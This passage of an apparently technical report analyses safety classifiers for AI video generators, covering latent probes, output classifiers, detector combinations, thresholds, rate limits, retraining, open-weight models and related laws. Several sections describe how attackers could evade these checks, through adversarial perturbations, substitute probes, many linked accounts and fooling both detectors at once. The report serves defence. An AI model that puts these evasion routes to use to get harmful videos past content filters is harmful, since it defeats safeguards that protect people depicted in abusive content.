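| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

The two checks' errors were close to independent, with correlations of about 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. In standard mode, both checks missed the same 27 images, compared with the 20 expected if their errors were independent, a difference that chance could just about explain.

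Thinking mode had lower detection rates, but it also produced fewer violations. The model turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images violated the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The violations that remained were apparently harder to recognise. After both checks, about 99% of the images in each mode were either acceptable or blocked.

A probe and an output classifier would probably share more errors than these two checks do, because the probe and classifier both score the same video, whereas a prompt check processes text and an image check processes a picture. For example, a cat in deep shadow might be hard for either the probe or the classifier to recognise. OpenAI's prompts were also designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an attacker who tried to fool both checks at once could make their errors much more correlated.

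Pang and colleagues tested LVD combined with the output classifier they had trained on finished video clips, giving each equal weight. The table compares the combination's accuracy with LVD's best accuracy for the same number of steps.

| Generator | Steps | LVD alone | Output classifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MagicTime | 20 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
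| AnimateDiff | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| AnimateDiff | 20 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| VideoCrafter | 10 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| VideoCrafter | 20 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The output classifier helped on two generators when LVD used only ten steps, but added nothing when LVD used 20. Both detectors use VideoMAE and score decoded frames from the same generator, so they probably share many errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairing an output classifier with a probe that reads the latent itself.

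It does show why companies may not want to block a clip whenever either detector flags it. On MagicTime, the output classifier wrongly flagged 44% of acceptable clips, and an either-detector rule would have blocked all of them. Weighting the two detectors' scores equally reduced the false alarm rate to 2% with 20 steps. But when a service combines scores this way, a very low score from a fooled detector can cancel out a correct warning from the other, so the rule that is most accurate on ordinary clips may work poorly against an attacker.

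### Output classifiers built for video

Some output classifiers are better than the one in Pang and colleagues' test. One is *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), which is built on a multimodal language model that takes in text and pictures together. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model returns a verdict on each rule with an explanation. A small network first divides the video into events, and SafeWatch examines one frame from each. For each rule, it then keeps only the parts of those frames that seem most relevant.

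The SafeWatch team trained and tested the model on 2 million real and generated videos in six categories. It outperformed the best existing video moderation models by 28.2% on this collection and by 13.6% on older benchmarks. A violation that lasts a fraction of a second might fall between the frames SafeWatch samples, whereas a probe that takes in the whole latent at least receives it. But SafeWatch can apply a new rule without retraining, unlike a probe with two fixed classes.

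*VSG-Safe*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, addresses violations that no single frame contains. Suppose a service bans videos of cats stalking birds. A clip might show a crouching cat, then an empty garden, then a bird on a fence. Each shot is harmless, so a classifier that scores frames separately would accept them all. VSG-Safe builds a scene graph, a record of the people and objects in the video, their attributes and their relationships. It updates the graph from frame to frame, then classifies it.

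Its average F1 was 97.62% overall and 96.84% on cases that require combining frames. Zhang and colleagues report an average lead of about 42% over seven other methods. They built some of the test videos themselves to include cross-frame cases, which probably widened that lead. F1 alone is also not enough to estimate how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary traffic.

A perturbation made to fool the probe would probably not change the objects in a scene graph or SafeWatch's description of a frame. But neural networks produce both, so an attacker with copies of those networks could search for perturbations that fool them too. Picking frames or building a graph may hide the gradients from the attacker without making the classifier more robust.

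### One violation in a thousand videos

The rarity of violations limits how strictly a service can set any of these classifiers. Suppose a service uses the larger probe built by Khatri and Prabhu, with its false-positive rate of roughly 1.1% to 1.6%, on a million videos, and one in 1,000 violates the rules:

- Of the 1,000 violating videos, the probe catches about 960 and misses 40.
- Of the 999,000 acceptable videos, it wrongly flags between 11,000 and 16,000.

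Only 6% to 8% of the flagged videos would be violations. Reviewing every flagged video for 30 seconds would take 100 to 141 hours. Khatri and Prabhu recommend human review for borderline cases instead of fully automatic blocking, partly because a false alarm denies someone a legitimate video.

Raising the threshold would lower the false-positive rate, but it would also reduce the margin on violating videos. No one has published the distribution of this probe's scores, so the estimates in the table assume that the raw scores of acceptable and violating clips follow two normal distributions with the same spread. They start from a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a recall of 96%. The table gives the margin of a typical violating clip in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the probe is linear and that the shortest successful perturbation of that clip initially has length 10.

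| False-positive rate | False alarms per million videos | Violating videos caught, of 1,000 | Typical margin | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 11,000 | 960 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.11% | 1,100 | 836 | 0.98 | 5.6 |
| 0.011% | 110 | 635 | 0.35 | 2.0 |

Changing the probe's threshold to cut false alarms to a tenth makes it miss four times as many ordinary violations, and makes a typical clip that it still catches much easier to perturb past detection. The results of a robustness test at one threshold therefore don't apply to a service that uses another.

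LVD shows a similar trade-off in real data. On MagicTime with 20 steps, raising the share of detectors required to flag a clip from 60% to 100% cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about zero, but lowered the true-positive rate from 99% to 81%. If all 20 detectors flag a clip, an attacker has to flip nine of them to evade detection at the 60% setting, but only one at the 100% setting.

Pang and colleagues tested 203 acceptable MagicTime clips, so even a false-alarm rate of "about zero" is uncertain. Zero false alarms among 203 clips would still be compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms in a million videos.

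A service could instead keep the lower threshold and ask an output classifier to confirm each flag before blocking the clip. If that classifier wrongly flags 3% of acceptable clips and its errors are independent, the 11,000 to 16,000 false alarms fall to between 330 and 480. At 95% recall, 912 of the 960 catches remain. But flagged clips need decoding, so the probe no longer saves that time on them, and an attacker needs to fool only the probe to get through. Blocking a clip when either classifier flags it would guard against evasion instead of reducing false alarms.

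### Query limits, penalties and retraining

An attacker without a copy of the probe needs either a good substitute for it or many queries to the service. Rate limits slow the second approach. Testing every entry of a CogVideoX latent separately takes 1.12 million queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, this would take 31 years from one account but only 11 days from 1,000 accounts. The service would also have to recognise linked accounts, or accounts that submit nearly identical latents.

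Withholding scores makes each query less informative. The company can return the same refusal whichever check blocked the clip. It can also delay the refusal until a normal generation would have finished, so that the timing doesn't reveal an early stop. The delay requires no computation, since the processor can move on to another request. An attacker would still learn whether each attempt succeeded, and these measures don't hinder someone who attacks a substitute probe on their own computer and uploads the result once.

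Account penalties can be more effective against repeated attempts. In the earlier repeated-prompt example, 25 attempts gave a 64% chance of at least one unflagged clip. If the company suspended the account after three blocked clips, that chance would fall to 11.5%.

However, the probe's false alarms make such a strict rule unfair. At a false-positive rate of 1.1% to 1.6%, and assuming independent errors, a user who makes 100 acceptable videos in a month has a 10% to 22% chance of collecting at least three false flags. Someone who often generates similar scenes could be falsely flagged more often, because the probe may repeat the same mistake. Penalties should therefore count only violations that a person or a stronger classifier has confirmed.

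Retraining the probe after an incident takes little computation. Based on the timings in the previous section, 150 passes through Khatri and Prabhu's 8,830 training clips would take about six hours on one processor. Finding the clips that evaded the probe is harder. The company could look for clips that the probe accepted and the output classifier flagged, but ordinary errors would outnumber attacks. In the million-video example, an output classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 such disagreements on acceptable clips, compared with 38 from violations that the probe missed. Ten disagreements from one account in a day would be a more useful signal than a single disagreement.

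The company should test the retrained probe with a new attack, because resistance to the old perturbations is weak evidence that it will resist others. OpenAI used red-team findings to adjust Sora 2's prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, but it doesn't report how much each adjustment helped.

### When the weights are public

None of these service-side layers apply when people run an open model on their own computers. Protection then has to come from the model's weights or from the sites that distribute models.

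Kamachee and colleagues examined how people use ten families of open video models by counting search results on Reddit and Civitai. They used sexual content in general as a stand-in for sexual deepfakes made without consent. Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the model mentions in three sexual-content forums on Reddit and 62% of the sexual-content model results on Civitai and an archive of it. CogVideoX accounted for less than 1% of each. Even a perfect probe for CogVideoX would therefore do little about this kind of abuse.

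Few developers describe safeguards inside their models. None of the ten technical reports covers a staged release or training to suppress sexual content. CogVideoX's developers told Kamachee and colleagues by email that they had filtered their training data and tested for such content, but gave no details.

The best evidence that filtering training data helps comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI left adult content in the training data for version 1 and removed it for version 2. On Civitai, three searches for sexual images returned at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because version 2 was much less popular overall. The ratio of sexual to other add-on models is a fairer measure, and it fell from 0.49 for version 1 to 0.20 for version 2. It rose to 0.69 for the later model SDXL, whose training data appears to have included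 adult content again. Differences in architecture and users' tastes may account for some of the change.

Filtered models can still relearn what the developer removed, but this takes data and effort, whereas disabling a separate classifier takes one line of code. Kamachee and colleagues also cite a method that suppresses sexual content in a diffusion model and withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining. Safeguards like these would suit downloadable models better than a probe would.

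Distribution sites can make harmful add-ons harder to find. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

A company can run every layer described here on a closed model, but keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee that it will do so or set suitable thresholds. In late December 2025, users of xAI's closed model Grok misused its image-editing feature to produce as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

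### Legal duties

Recent laws give companies stronger reasons to catch some kinds of violation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July 2026, bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in pictures, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

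In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty begins only after a victim reports a published image, so a probe can't fulfil it. A service with a public feed, as Sora had, also needs a reporting system and a way to find copies.

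Neither law protects a company for keeping its error rate below a particular level, but both make a missed violation more serious relative to a false alarm. This is a reason to set lower thresholds for sexual content involving real people than for content such as gore. OpenAI did something similar for Sora 2 by applying extra classifiers to videos of real people and stricter limits to content involving minors.

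The law also restricts testing. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, and a company can't assume that a safety purpose excuses generating or keeping it. Kamachee and colleagues cite legal barriers as one reason for the limited research on sexual video generation. OpenAI's published detection rates for Sora 2 don't include child sexual abuse material, although the company had classifiers for it. Tests with a harmless stand-in category can't establish the detection rate for the real material.

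Storing latents would let a company rescore old clips with a retrained probe, and a CogVideoX latent takes only about 2.2 megabytes at 16 bits per number. But anyone with the public decoder can turn a latent back into the video. The safest course is to treat the latent of an illegal video like the video itself, with the same limits on who may access it and how long the company may keep it.
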